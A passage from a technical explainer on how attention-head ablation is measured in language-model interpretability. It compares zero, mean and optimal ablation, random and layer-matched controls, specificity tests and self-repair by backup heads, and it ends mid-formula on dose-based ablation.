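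The researchers settled on knocking out three heads in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other two models. These knockouts raised the share of answers giving the true count from 46% to 78% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 38% to 71% in Qwen2-VL and from 31% to 71% in Janus-Pro. Random damage would be unlikely to make a model count better, so the improvement suggests that the heads contributed to the errors. This check works here because the behaviour under study is a mistake. When the behaviour is a correct answer, damage and the loss of a real contribution both lower the score, and the researcher needs another way to tell them apart.

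### Choosing the replacement that does the least harm

Li and Janson propose to look for the best replacement instead of guessing at one. Their optimal ablation inserts a constant vector a*, the same on every prompt of the task, chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(model with the head's output set to a, intact model)]

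Here L is a loss that grows as the two sets of predictions move apart, and E is the average over prompts. There is no formula for a*, so it is estimated by starting from the head's mean output and improving it step by step with gradient descent, the method that also trains the network.

The reason for choosing a* is that no replacement without information about the prompt does less harm. Such a replacement may be fixed, like zero or the mean, or random, like the head's output on a randomly drawn prompt. Either way, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses of constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them, the loss of a*. Zero ablation and optimal ablation both remove all the information the head's output carries about the prompt, so if zeroing does nine times as much harm, the excess must come from what the zeros do to the later layers.

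Li and Janson found about this factor of nine on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They knocked out each attention head and feed-forward block in turn and compared the increase in loss across methods. The second column of the table gives the loss under optimal ablation as a percentage of the loss under each other method, for the median component. The third gives the rank correlation with matched-prompt replacement, which Li and Janson regard as the best of the older methods when good matched prompts are available.

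| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output on a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over prompts with random names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Output on a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

On these figures, most of the measured harm from the usual knockouts is spoofing. Even mean ablation, often the cautious choice, does about three times as much harm as necessary. The choice of knockout also affects which components rank as most important. With a correlation of 0.590, zeroing would give a noticeably different list from matched prompts.

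The numbers don't translate directly into N, because the loss covers the whole prediction while N measures one margin. A replacement could disturb other parts of the prediction without moving that margin much. The guarantee also applies only to the loss. Choosing the constant that gives the lowest N wouldn't make sense either, because a researcher could then pick a vector that pushes hard towards the right answer and report that the head was never needed.

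Optimal ablation can miss a head's contribution because the constant can carry whatever all the prompts have in common, though it carries nothing about the individual prompt. If the answer is always A, gradient descent may find a constant that favours A, and the head will look dispensable. In the name task the answers vary, so a constant cannot supply them. Li and Janson also concede that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value might convey some information to the later layers.

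Computation is another obstacle, because each head or set of heads needs its own fitted constant, and the best values change with the set. Li and Janson found that this takes too much computation for search methods that test large numbers of candidate sets. *Thinking Sparks!* cites optimal ablation as a stronger alternative to zeroing, but uses zeros and leaves optimal ablation for future work.

### Where the procedures disagree and where they agree

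In 2026 an independent researcher posted a small study on a forum in which the choice of replacement reversed the result. The study used Gemma-2-2B and a sparse autoencoder, which separates the residual stream into thousands of signals called features. One feature in layer 12 responds when a word occurs for the second time. The researcher ran 2,000 artificial sequences, each with a repeated token, and knocked out the heads of that layer one at a time. Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activity by 57% (N = 0.57), while replacing the head's output with its mean over the same sequences raised the activity by 7% (N = −0.07). With mean replacement, no head in the layer seemed to drive the feature.

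The researcher's explanation is that heads never output exactly zero in training, so zeroing one provokes an unpredictable response. That is plausible, but the mean may instead be hiding a real effect, because all 2,000 sequences used to compute it repeat a token. If head 3 writes a fixed vector whenever a token repeats, and the feature responds to that vector, then the mean contains the whole vector and inserting the mean removes nothing. The same thing happens in the last row of the first table, where a head that does respond to the hint scores 0.00. Averaging over sequences without repetition would help decide between the two explanations.

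The experiment also covered only one model and layer, and the effect sizes come from one run. When the researcher removed head 6, a different feature in the same layer, which responds to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% under both zero and mean ablation. The two procedures can therefore give similar results for one head and very different results for a neighbouring one.

Bair and colleagues found that zeroing and mean ablation gave similar results for the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B on which mathematics depended most. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, zeroing lowered accuracy by 40.6 points and mean ablation by 36.3. Intact accuracy was 78.5%, so N is about 0.52 for zeroing and 0.46 for mean ablation. On plain arithmetic, the losses were 60.2 and 55.4 points. Both differences between the methods are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Scores on general benchmarks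 fell by one point with either method.

They had chosen the five heads by zeroing random groups of heads a hundred or more times and using a regression to work out which ones mattered. If zeroing had mainly picked out heads because losing their average output does damage, mean ablation should have caused a much smaller loss. It didn't, which is good evidence that the model needs what these heads write about each problem. (The paper doesn't state what the mean is taken over, so this assumes that the mean doesn't itself cause much damage.) The agreement also fits earlier research on the same model, which found that one of the heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum and another to the second. The numbers differ from problem to problem, so most of what these two heads usefully write is deviation from their average, which both procedures remove.

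In the off-by-one experiment, Ye and colleagues knocked out the six heads in three ways, replacing their output with zeros, with its average over ordinary sums, or with their output on the matched list. The intact model gave the answer with the extra one 86% of the time. After each of the three knockouts, it never gave that answer and always gave the ordinary sum. Since the model still added correctly, breakdown is an unlikely explanation.

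But accuracy is a coarse measure for this comparison. A knockout that leaves 6 barely ahead of 7 scores the same 0% and 100% as one that puts 6 far ahead. Ye and colleagues found the heads using a finer score, the change in the margin between the two answers divided by the difference between the two kinds of prompt, which is N with the sign reversed. They don't report this score for the three replacements, so the experiment shows that all three are strong enough to change the answer, but not whether they would give similar fractions.

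The choice of replacement seems to matter most for heads with a large constant output, for effects measured from zero on one kind of prompt, and for large groups of heads. It matters less when the useful part of a head's output changes with each prompt. Researchers rarely know in advance which kind of head they are studying, but running both zero and mean ablation takes little compute. If the scores are close, as with the mathematics heads, that mostly settles whether the replacement matters. If zeroing scores much higher, the next step is to replace the output with its average over prompts where the behaviour doesn't occur. If this also gives a high score, the head is probably contributing something specific to the behaviour that the first average had preserved. If the score is low, the model depends on a constant that has little to do with the behaviour.

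### The case for complete removal

None of this makes zero ablation a mistake. *Thinking Sparks!* defends it as the answer to a plain question: what happens to the model's performance if a group of heads is switched off completely? Someone who deletes heads to make a model smaller and faster needs to know exactly that. The zeros are then the intended change, and any damage they do is part of the answer. (Even so, a developer could delete a head and keep its average as a stored vector at almost no cost, so mean ablation has a practical use here too.)

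The paper also reports trouble making mean ablation work. A good reference average should come from prompts with the same layout, at the same position. The paper studies models that write long solutions to mathematics problems. These problems differ in length and content, and the model may be at any stage of its reasoning, so there is no obvious set to average over. A pilot used mean ablation anyway, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition. Knocking out five heads that had emerged with reasoning training lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did separately knocking out five heads that belonged to the original model.

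They concluded that mean ablation hardly distinguishes between the two groups, but the groups may instead matter about equally. A procedure that separates them more sharply is better only if the extra separation reflects what the heads contribute, and it could just as well reflect the size of their average outputs. In the main experiment, zeroing didn't separate them by much either. It lowered the score on the same competition from 66.2 to 59.0 when applied to the reasoning heads and to 53.0 when applied to the original model's heads, so the original model's heads mattered more.

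The same experiment included a third group of five to ten heads, identified using general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Zeroing them reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 0 on all four of its mathematics and science benchmarks, an N of 1.00 each time. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the TriviaQA heads raised the score on one of those benchmarks from 40 to 50, an N of −0.25. The first result is sound as a statement about complete removal, since the small model cannot do mathematics with those heads at zero. Concluding that it does its mathematics in heads found with trivia questions would be a much bigger step.

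## The view that effects should be reported in raw units against matched controls

Removing other heads as a control is another way to tell general damage from the loss of a specific contribution. If zeroing any ten heads brought a small model's mathematics score to 0, the same result for ten particular heads would be little evidence that those heads contribute specifically to mathematics.

On the third view, a researcher who claims that some heads are necessary should first report the drop in nats from removing them next to the drop from removing comparable heads, and only then report any fraction. The researcher should measure both drops on prompts that were not used to choose the heads.

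### Where the hook goes

Huang's study of GPT-2 small illustrates this approach. In its main task, copying, each prompt consists of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth.

To knock out a head, a researcher attaches a hook, a short function that changes the numbers passing through one part of the model. Huang attaches it to the input of the output projection, because the heads are already mixed in the attention layer's finished output. A run with the hook in the wrong place produces no sign of the error, since the model still works, its output changes and the code still ranks the heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with six layers, the effects from the two placements correlate at r = 0.001, compared with 0.057 in GPT-2 small, and the two top-five lists again share no head. Huang's code therefore tests the hook before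 every experiment, checking that it zeroes only one head's entries and that the original output returns when the hook is removed.

A hook can also fail by having no effect. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) discarded two experiments for this reason. In one, an intermediate analysis step had silently detached the hooks, and in the other, the function that checked the knockout also switched it off. The results looked exactly like those from heads that don't matter. Alam now confirms before each run that the knockout changes both the next-token probabilities and the generated text.

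### Accuracy at its floor and near its ceiling

GPT-2 small copies the right word 99.5% of the time, but it never correctly answers sums such as "Q: 7+5=" with numbers up to 20. Accuracy on the sums is already 0%, so every knockout leaves it unchanged and every head looks unnecessary (a floor effect). The problem is milder near the ceiling. A large enough loss still lowers accuracy there, but removing a head can greatly reduce the model's confidence without changing its first choice.

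Huang measures the log-probability of the correct answer, which averages −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for sums. The copying average corresponds to a probability of about 0.44, so the correct word usually ranks first even though the model typically gives it less than half the probability. Its probability can fall a good deal before another word ranks higher.

Unlike a margin, a log-probability has no value at which the behaviour is absent. It is 0 when the model is certain and falls without limit, so there is no obvious E to divide by, which is one practical reason to leave the result in nats. Nats also have a direct meaning, since a drop of 0.41 nats multiplies the probability of the correct word by 0.66, whatever it was before.

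A log-probability has no lower limit, so it can fall substantially after a knockout even if the model hardly showed the behaviour before. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) zeroed five first-layer heads of the model OLMo 1B on 2,000 artificial copying prompts. The average loss (the negative log-probability) rose from 9.47 to 11.33 nats. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give 10.8, so the intact model, with 1% of its answers correct, was not much better than guessing, and after the knockout it was worse. Xu counts this as a pass because loss, accuracy and the correct token's logit all moved in the expected direction. The heads clearly affect the output, but it is doubtful that the model was copying before the knockout.

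### Choosing the heads on one half of the data

Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 copying prompts, selected the five with the largest drops, and measured their effect on another 100 prompts. The second set is needed because, even if no head had any effect, the best five of 144 would average about two standard errors above zero on the prompts used to choose them. On new prompts, they would average about zero.

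The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974), and removing the five selected heads worsened the model's predictions by 0.412 nats on the new prompts. Huang compared this effect with two kinds of control, each drawn 1,000 times. The first uses any five heads in the model. The second replaces each selected head with another from its own layer, because everything later in the model depends on the early layers, and four of the five selected heads are in the first two.

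| Average drop in log-probability (nats) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Five random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Five heads from the same layers, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus sums | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus sums | 0.011 | 0.023 |

In both models, none of the 1,000 draws of either kind matched the selected heads. The controls required no extra computation, because Huang had already measured every head separately and only had to average different groups of five. The whole GPT-2 experiment ran in under four minutes on a laptop processor. Because of this shortcut, 0.412 is the average effect of five separate knockouts. Removing all five heads together might have more or less than five times that effect, and the experiment doesn't show which.

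### How many control sets are enough

The usual summary of such a comparison is a p-value. If b of R control sets do at least as well as the selected set, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The added ones count the selected set as one of the draws, so p cannot be 0. For Huang's main result, p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

With 20 random control sets, the formula also can't give a value below 1/21, or 0.048, however large the effect. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) reached this limit in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, which studies Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Researchers often look for "visual heads" by ranking heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag ranked the heads under every combination of two kinds of question (what is happening in a numbered panel, or where a named object is), three places to read the attention from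 (the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the generated answer) and two sources of images. This gave 12 sets of 100 heads, each about 9% of the model's heads.

They tested each set on photographs from a different collection. The model had to choose which of four things a photograph showed while the knockout blocked the set's attention to the image. To correct for side effects, they subtracted the drop in the designated answer's probability when the photograph showed none of the four. Seven of the 12 sets did more harm than any of their 20 layer-matched random sets, which gave each of the seven p = 0.048, the lowest possible value with 20 draws. But running 12 tests raises the chance of a false positive, and the correction they used (Holm's) multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. The result is at least 0.57, so no set could have passed.

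With 12 tests, a corrected p-value below 0.05 requires at least 240 random draws. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets to test the two head sets with the largest effects, both found by asking for a named object and reading attention from the question. Removing these two sets lowered the probability by 0.116 and 0.126, while removing the random sets lowered it by almost exactly zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The selected sets' effects were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the control mean, with a corrected p of 0.048. Five other sets had larger effects than all 20 of their controls, but they remain undecided because 20 draws are too few to reach significance.

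Random heads are a weak comparison if the selected heads are unusual in some uninteresting way, so Kadir and Sonntag also built sets that should do general damage when blocked, including three whole layers, 400 random heads and the heads that attend most to text. Blocking these heads' attention to the image lowered the score by at most 0.025. The 100 heads that attend most to images scored −0.002, so attending heavily to the image does not make a head necessary for recognising what is in it.

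A single random set can be very misleading. Kadir and Sonntag redirected the heads' attention towards one part of an image instead of blocking it, and measured how far the answer followed. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and no selected set beat its layer-matched controls. Two earlier studies of visual heads had each compared their heads with one random set.

When the controls for a single head come from its own layer, the number of heads in that layer limits how low p can be. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which leaves 11 controls and a lowest possible p of 1/12, or about 0.083. The researcher can either show that the head's effect is much larger than those of the other heads in the layer, or add controls from nearby layers.

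Controls should also match the selected set in size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares candidate circuits, groups of components that supposedly produce a behaviour together, with random circuits of increasing size. Under zero ablation, the candidate circuits stood out less as the random circuits grew. This is expected because ablating a larger random circuit removes more of the model and is more likely to remove parts of the candidate.

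Dividing an effect by the spread of the controls can also mislead. Xu uses only five random sets per test and reports how many standard deviations the candidate lies above them. One group of heads in OLMo 1B scored 36, which Xu attributes to the five controls having almost identical effects. In Pythia 1B, a single knockout scored 1.95 standard deviations on the loss and 52.5 on the logit of the correct token. Five controls are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and readers can judge the result without one if they see the effect in nats and the controls separately.

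### Whether the effect is specific to the task

Removing a head that the model needs for everything will have a much larger effect on any one task than removing random heads. To test whether the five selected heads matter specifically for copying, Huang repeated the knockouts on the sums and subtracted that effect from the 0.412 nats measured on copying. This left 0.139 nats, so the effect on sums must have been about 0.27 nats. Random sets of five heads often gave differences as large as 0.139 (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), although removing the selected heads still had a clearly larger effect on copying than either kind of control. Huang concludes that the heads have a real effect in GPT-2 small, but not that the effect is specific to copying. In DistilGPT2 the effect did look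 specific (p = 0.001).

GPT-2 small cannot add, so sums are an odd comparison, and a second task that the model can do would make a better test. The knockout presumably removed something that the model uses on both tasks. The selected heads also give some reason to expect a general role. Looking up what followed a word earlier takes heads in two different layers, so the three selected heads in the first layer could at most do the first step.

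*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines the same question for six tasks in five models, including addition, logic and school science questions. The circuits consist of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, chosen on 1,000 examples per task and tested on 200 others. For most tasks, removing the circuit hurt performance more than removing the same number and type of random components. But removing another task's circuit hurt nearly as much. The average difference between removing a task's own circuit and another's was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one selection method and 5.4 with another. With circuits made of individual neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points.

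This warning concerns coarse components more than heads. Feed-forward blocks make up over 90% of some of these circuits, and only three of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B are heads. One attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to the relevant words whatever the task. Addition was an exception. Removing only the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

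Heads can also pass a specificity test without doing what the researcher supposes. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* scores a set of heads by the damage that removing them does to one kind of prompt, minus the largest damage to any other kind. In one Qwen model, removing five heads caused 1.875 nats of damage on problems that add or subtract clock times and at most 0.486 on any other kind of prompt. Restoring the leading head's output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggest, but do not establish, that this head determines which operation the model performs.

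To test that, the study copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209 nats, but copying output from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338 nats. Without this control, the first increase would have looked like a successful transfer of the instruction to add, when the head was in fact passing on something about the prompt in general. All eight heads or sets of heads in the study's summary that had passed the repair test failed this one.

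These failures don't prove that heads never carry an operation. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. As a check on the method, inserting a signal already known to specify a task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open. The same signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly instructed the model to do something else, as in the head experiments, so the test may miss some real transfers.

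### When broken answers count as an improvement

If the behaviour under study is a fault, damaging the model can appear to correct it. Alam examines a method that finds "bias heads" and zeroes them. The model plays a character and answers questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. After a knockout, some answers are too garbled to count as either.

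Alam excludes garbled answers and calculates the unfair share from the fair and unfair answers alone. In an early test with 100 questions, the intact Qwen model gave 98 unfair answers and 2 fair ones. After Alam zeroed a set of random heads, it gave 80 unfair, 2 fair and 18 garbled. Counting the garbled answers would make the unfair share drop from 98% to 80%, but excluding them keeps it at about 98%.

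| Denominator | Unfair rate, intact | Unfair rate, after the knockout | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and unfair answers only | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.004 |
| All 100 answers | 0.980 | 0.800 | 0.18 |

Removing random heads made the model no fairer, since it gave two fair answers both before and after. With all 100 answers in the denominator, however, those heads appear to account for 18% of the model's bias.

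Leaving out the unclassifiable answers is not always enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing one set of heads chosen by the method made 25 of 80 answers unclassifiable. Among the other 55, the unfair rate was 0.582, down from 0.708 in the intact model. No other chosen set reduced the rate, and this reduction would give an N of 0.18. Alam rejects the result because a breakdown of that size may affect some kinds of answer more than others. The paper excludes every knockout that makes more than 20% of the answers unclassifiable.

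After that exclusion, none of the chosen sets reduced unfairness. The controls varied too much for a single one to be useful. The intact Qwen model had an unfair rate of 0.762. Of ten layer-matched random sets, one broke the model and the other nine gave unfair rates from 0.641 to 1.000, which correspond to N values from 0.16 to −0.31.

A null result like this could simply mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Alam addresses this by reversing the method to select heads that score highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Zeroing those heads turned 8 fair answers unfair in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and no unfair answers became fair. The experiment could evidently detect an effect of that size.

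The 80 test questions were different from the 60 used to find the heads, but the same rule labeled the answers in both sets. That rule labels an answer unfair largely because the answer names a group. If the heads respond to group names and not to bias, testing them on new questions scored by the same rule will not reveal the problem.

### Why the fraction is still needed

People who prefer fractions object first that effects in nats can't be compared directly across models. Removing the selected heads worsens GPT-2 small's performance by 0.412 nats and DistilGPT2's by 0.586. This difference doesn't show that the smaller model depends more on its heads, because the two models may spread their logits differently and five heads are twice as large a share of DistilGPT2's total. A small change in nats can also be nearly the whole effect, as with the single head in Li, Khargonekar and Shen's symbol-counting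 experiment.

They can also point out that beating the controls is a weak test. In a second experiment, Kadir and Sonntag arranged four photographs in a square and asked which of four things the picture showed, only one of which was in it. They blocked the heads' attention to the photograph with the answer, then to one of the others, and took the difference in the probability of the right answer. Greying out the photograph, so that no head could get information from it, gave a difference of 0.716, the most a knockout could be expected to achieve. The table gives the results for the six sets of heads found with comic strips. The percentages are each effect divided by that maximum.

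| Question used to find the heads, and where attention was read | Effect on the probability | Share of the maximum | p against 100 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered panel, last token | 0.004 | 0.6% | 0.010 |
| Numbered panel, generated answer | 0.226 | 32% | 0.010 |
| Numbered panel, question | 0.194 | 27% | 0.010 |
| Named object, last token | 0.005 | 0.7% | 0.11 |
| Named object, generated answer | 0.247 | 34% | 0.010 |
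| Named object, question | 0.381 | 53% | 0.010 |

The first and last sets have the same p-value, the lowest that 100 draws allow, though one accounts for about half of what the model gets from the photograph and the other for almost nothing. The random sets had so little effect that even an effect of 0.004 was larger than all of theirs. The p-value shows only that these heads have more effect than others, not that their effect is large.

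### Reporting the fraction and the control together

Nothing forces a choice between the two, because the same calculation works for the control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* puts both into one formula. Let A be the intact model's accuracy, A_set its accuracy without the selected components and A_control its accuracy without the random ones. Then

necessity = (A_control − A_set) / A

which is the same as

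(A − A_set) / A − (A − A_control) / A = N_set − N_control

The score is the fraction of the effect reverted by removing the selected components minus the fraction reverted by removing the controls. It is convenient for comparing many tasks, but different results can give the same score. Removing the selected components might revert 0.3 of the effect while removing random ones reverts none, or the two fractions might be 0.9 and 0.6. Both cases score 0.3, but in the second the model is fragile and the knockout is probably too large to be informative.

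Reporting the two fractions separately avoids this. Saha Roy does so for his diagnosis codes, and also reports results for the bottom-ranked sets. For the later characters of a code, removing eight random heads destroyed none of the margin, but removing 100 random heads destroyed 0.26 of it. Removing the top 100 destroyed far more, 2.21, but the control shows that removing 100 heads does noticeable harm whichever heads they are.

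The report should also give the effect in nats, partly because a fraction means little when the baseline effect is very small. For head X in the made-up example, a full result might be that removing it reverts 0.6 nats of the hint's 2.0-nat effect (N = 0.30) on prompts not used to select it, while removing any of the other 11 heads in its layer reverts between −0.1 and 0.1 nats (N from −0.05 to 0.05). The difference between 0.30 and 0.05 is clear even though p cannot be lower than 0.083 with only 11 controls.

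## Whether other components compensate for the head removed

After a knockout, some later parts of the model may contribute more towards the answer. Researchers call this self-repair. It lowers the fraction reverted, N, so a head can directly contribute most of the margin and still score close to zero.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first found self-repair in GPT-2 small, on indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John). In "Interpretability in the Wild", Wang and colleagues (2022) identified three name mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When the researchers knocked out these heads, other late heads, which they called backup name movers, did more of the copying. They also found negative name movers, which lower the right name's score, and these lowered it less after the knockout.

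Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this shift in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by zeroing the three name movers and adding up what each group of heads writes directly towards the right name, in nats.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
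| Margin (includes parts other than heads) | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers directly write an amount equal to 98% of the margin, but removing them reverts only 0.28 of 2.57 nats, an N of 0.11. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to the eight backups, but by their figures the other 133 heads gained slightly more than the backups did. Those 133 include the negative name movers, so part of the gain probably comes from weaker opposition.

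### Self-repair on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this compensation the Hydra effect. They knocked out whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B on factual prompts and found that later layers partly compensated. Some of the compensation came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer and lowered it less after the knockout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the same happens with single heads on ordinary text. They define

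self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the knockout and ΔDE is the change in what the head itself writes towards that token. If a head wrote 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The same subtraction works for a margin. If DE is the head's direct contribution to a margin E, R is the self-repair, and the replacement contributes nothing directly, then

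N = (DE − R) / E

For the name movers, N is (2.52 − 2.24) / 2.57 = 0.11. A low N can therefore come from a small contribution or from a large one that the rest of the model mostly compensated for.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, over a million tokens of training data. For many heads, especially in later layers, the logit fell by less than the head's direct contribution. Other components usually compensated for only part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct contribution, but the size of that contribution on a token had no clear relation to how much the logit changed. A researcher therefore can't correct N for compensation by multiplying it by a standard factor.

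They are less worried about studies that only sort heads into important and unimportant. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so those heads stay at the top of the list even if they lose a good part of their measured effect. Borderline heads may end up in the wrong group.

### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Some self-repair happens without any other head or neuron changing its output. Before the model computes the logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. The output of a head that supports the answer often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing the head shortens the vector. The divisor then shrinks, which scales up the remaining contributions to the logits.

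For a head with no later components to influence, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S is the divisor before the knockout and S′ the divisor after it. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 above the average logit, the head writes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50.

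A margin is a difference between logits, so the formula also holds for a margin. The rescaling then amplifies a much smaller quantity. If the margin is 2.0 nats and the head contributes 0.5 nats, the first term adds only 0.04, and N is 0.235 instead of 0.25. Self-repair that looks large in the correct token's logit may hardly affect a fraction calculated from a margin.

For one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, layer normalisation's divisor shrank on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with output from another text, 99% when it was replaced with an average and 100% when it was set to zero. Across models, Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% to layer normalisation, but they describe this share in two ways. Their measurement divides the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct contribution, with each token's value capped between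 0 and 100%. Their discussion instead gives about 30% as a share of the self-repair. If the model repairs half of a head's contribution, 30% of the contribution is 60% of the repair. They call the measured figure directional, so it supports the claim that normalisation matters but is not precise enough to use as a correction.

### Components that switch on and components that stop opposing

The rest of the repair comes from later heads and feed-forward neurons. These components may be inactive while the head is working and become active when it is removed, or they may normally oppose the head's signal, so that removing the signal also removes their opposition.

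Rushing and Nanda found many cases of the second kind, which they call anti-erasure. For example, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the early component removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. When they knocked out a head just before the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most on a given token had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. A few neurons often did much of the repairing, but which ones depended on the prompt. No single neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

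They also discuss why a model might contain something like a backup. Perhaps each layer improves a running guess, and the first head able to do a job does it and signals that it is done. If that head is removed, there is no signal, so a later head does the job. In support, they report that backup name movers do ordinary name copying on other text, and start doing it on the original task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But they have the impression that some basic heads, such as those that look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, are not repaired, so the idea cannot explain every case.

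The two readings can produce the same score. In both columns of the invented example below, head A writes 2.0 nats towards the answer and the intact margin is 2.0. In the backup case, head B writes nothing while A is present and 1.4 nats when A is missing. In the opposition case, B writes −1.4 nats in response to A's output, and the rest of the model supplies 1.4.

| Removed | Margin, backup | N, backup | Margin, opposition | N, opposition |
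|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | – | 2.0 | – |
| A | 1.4 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.00 | 3.4 | −0.70 |
| A and B | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 0.30 |

Head A scores 0.30 in both cases. In the backup case, A supplies the intact model's whole margin, so 0.30 greatly understates its contribution. In the opposition case, A's output causes B's −1.4 nats, so A adds only 0.6 nats on balance and 0.30 fairly measures its net contribution.

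Neither pair of single-head scores adds up to the joint score. With the backup, 0.30 and 0.00 sum to 0.30, but removing both heads reverts everything. If B could replace A completely, both single scores would be 0 and the joint score would still be 1. In general,

N(A and B) = N(A) + N(B) + interaction

and the interaction is 0.70 in both cases. So a gap between the joint score and the sum shows that the heads affect each other's contribution, but it doesn't show which reading is right. Knocking out B alone does, because the margin stays put if B was inactive and rises if B was opposing.

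### Finding backups by joint removal

A completely inactive backup has no effect when a researcher removes it from the intact model, just like a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a head's activity, gradient and single knockout in the intact model can always tell the two apart. Their method removes the main heads first and asks whose knockout now matters more:

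score(B) = size of B's effect with A removed − size of B's effect with A present

The size of an effect is the squared change in the logits of all tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. In the example, the backup has a positive score, while the opposing head has a negative score because removing it has no effect once A is gone. The method therefore searches for backups and excludes components that only stop opposing.

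Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads by how much this changed the effect of knocking out each one. A randomly chosen head from the eight known backups ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.5 by chance. The probability was 0.60 when heads were ranked by single knockouts in the intact model and 0.76 when they were ranked by effect size after the name movers were removed, so the change identified backups better than either measurement alone. Still, only four of the top eight heads were known backups.

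The result depends on which heads they remove first. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and total change in the output. Removing those sets gave an average of 0.40, no better than guessing. Layer normalisation doesn't explain the result. When they fixed the divisors at their values in the intact model, the known backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects and the ranking improved to 0.98.

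They then tested whether the backups maintain the margin. After removing the name movers, they fixed the eight backups' outputs at their values in the intact model, so that the backups could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by another 0.57 nats. This raises N for the name movers from 0.11 to about 0.33, still far below the 98% that they write directly. Fixing the method's own top eight heads instead lowered the margin by 0.90 nats, which gives an N of about 0.46.

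Removing the name movers and the backups together shows the same dependence, doing 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across 12 tests of four types of head, the score agreed in direction with independently measured repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for the second reading in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They vary how much of the signal they remove because they think a full knockout, which gives only one data point, cannot settle the question. A component that switches on and one that responds in proportion to the missing signal may show the same response to a full knockout.

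They gave four instruction-tuned models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. If m is the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is the activation on the other statement minus the activation on this one, then setting the neuron to a value v gives the dose

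λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

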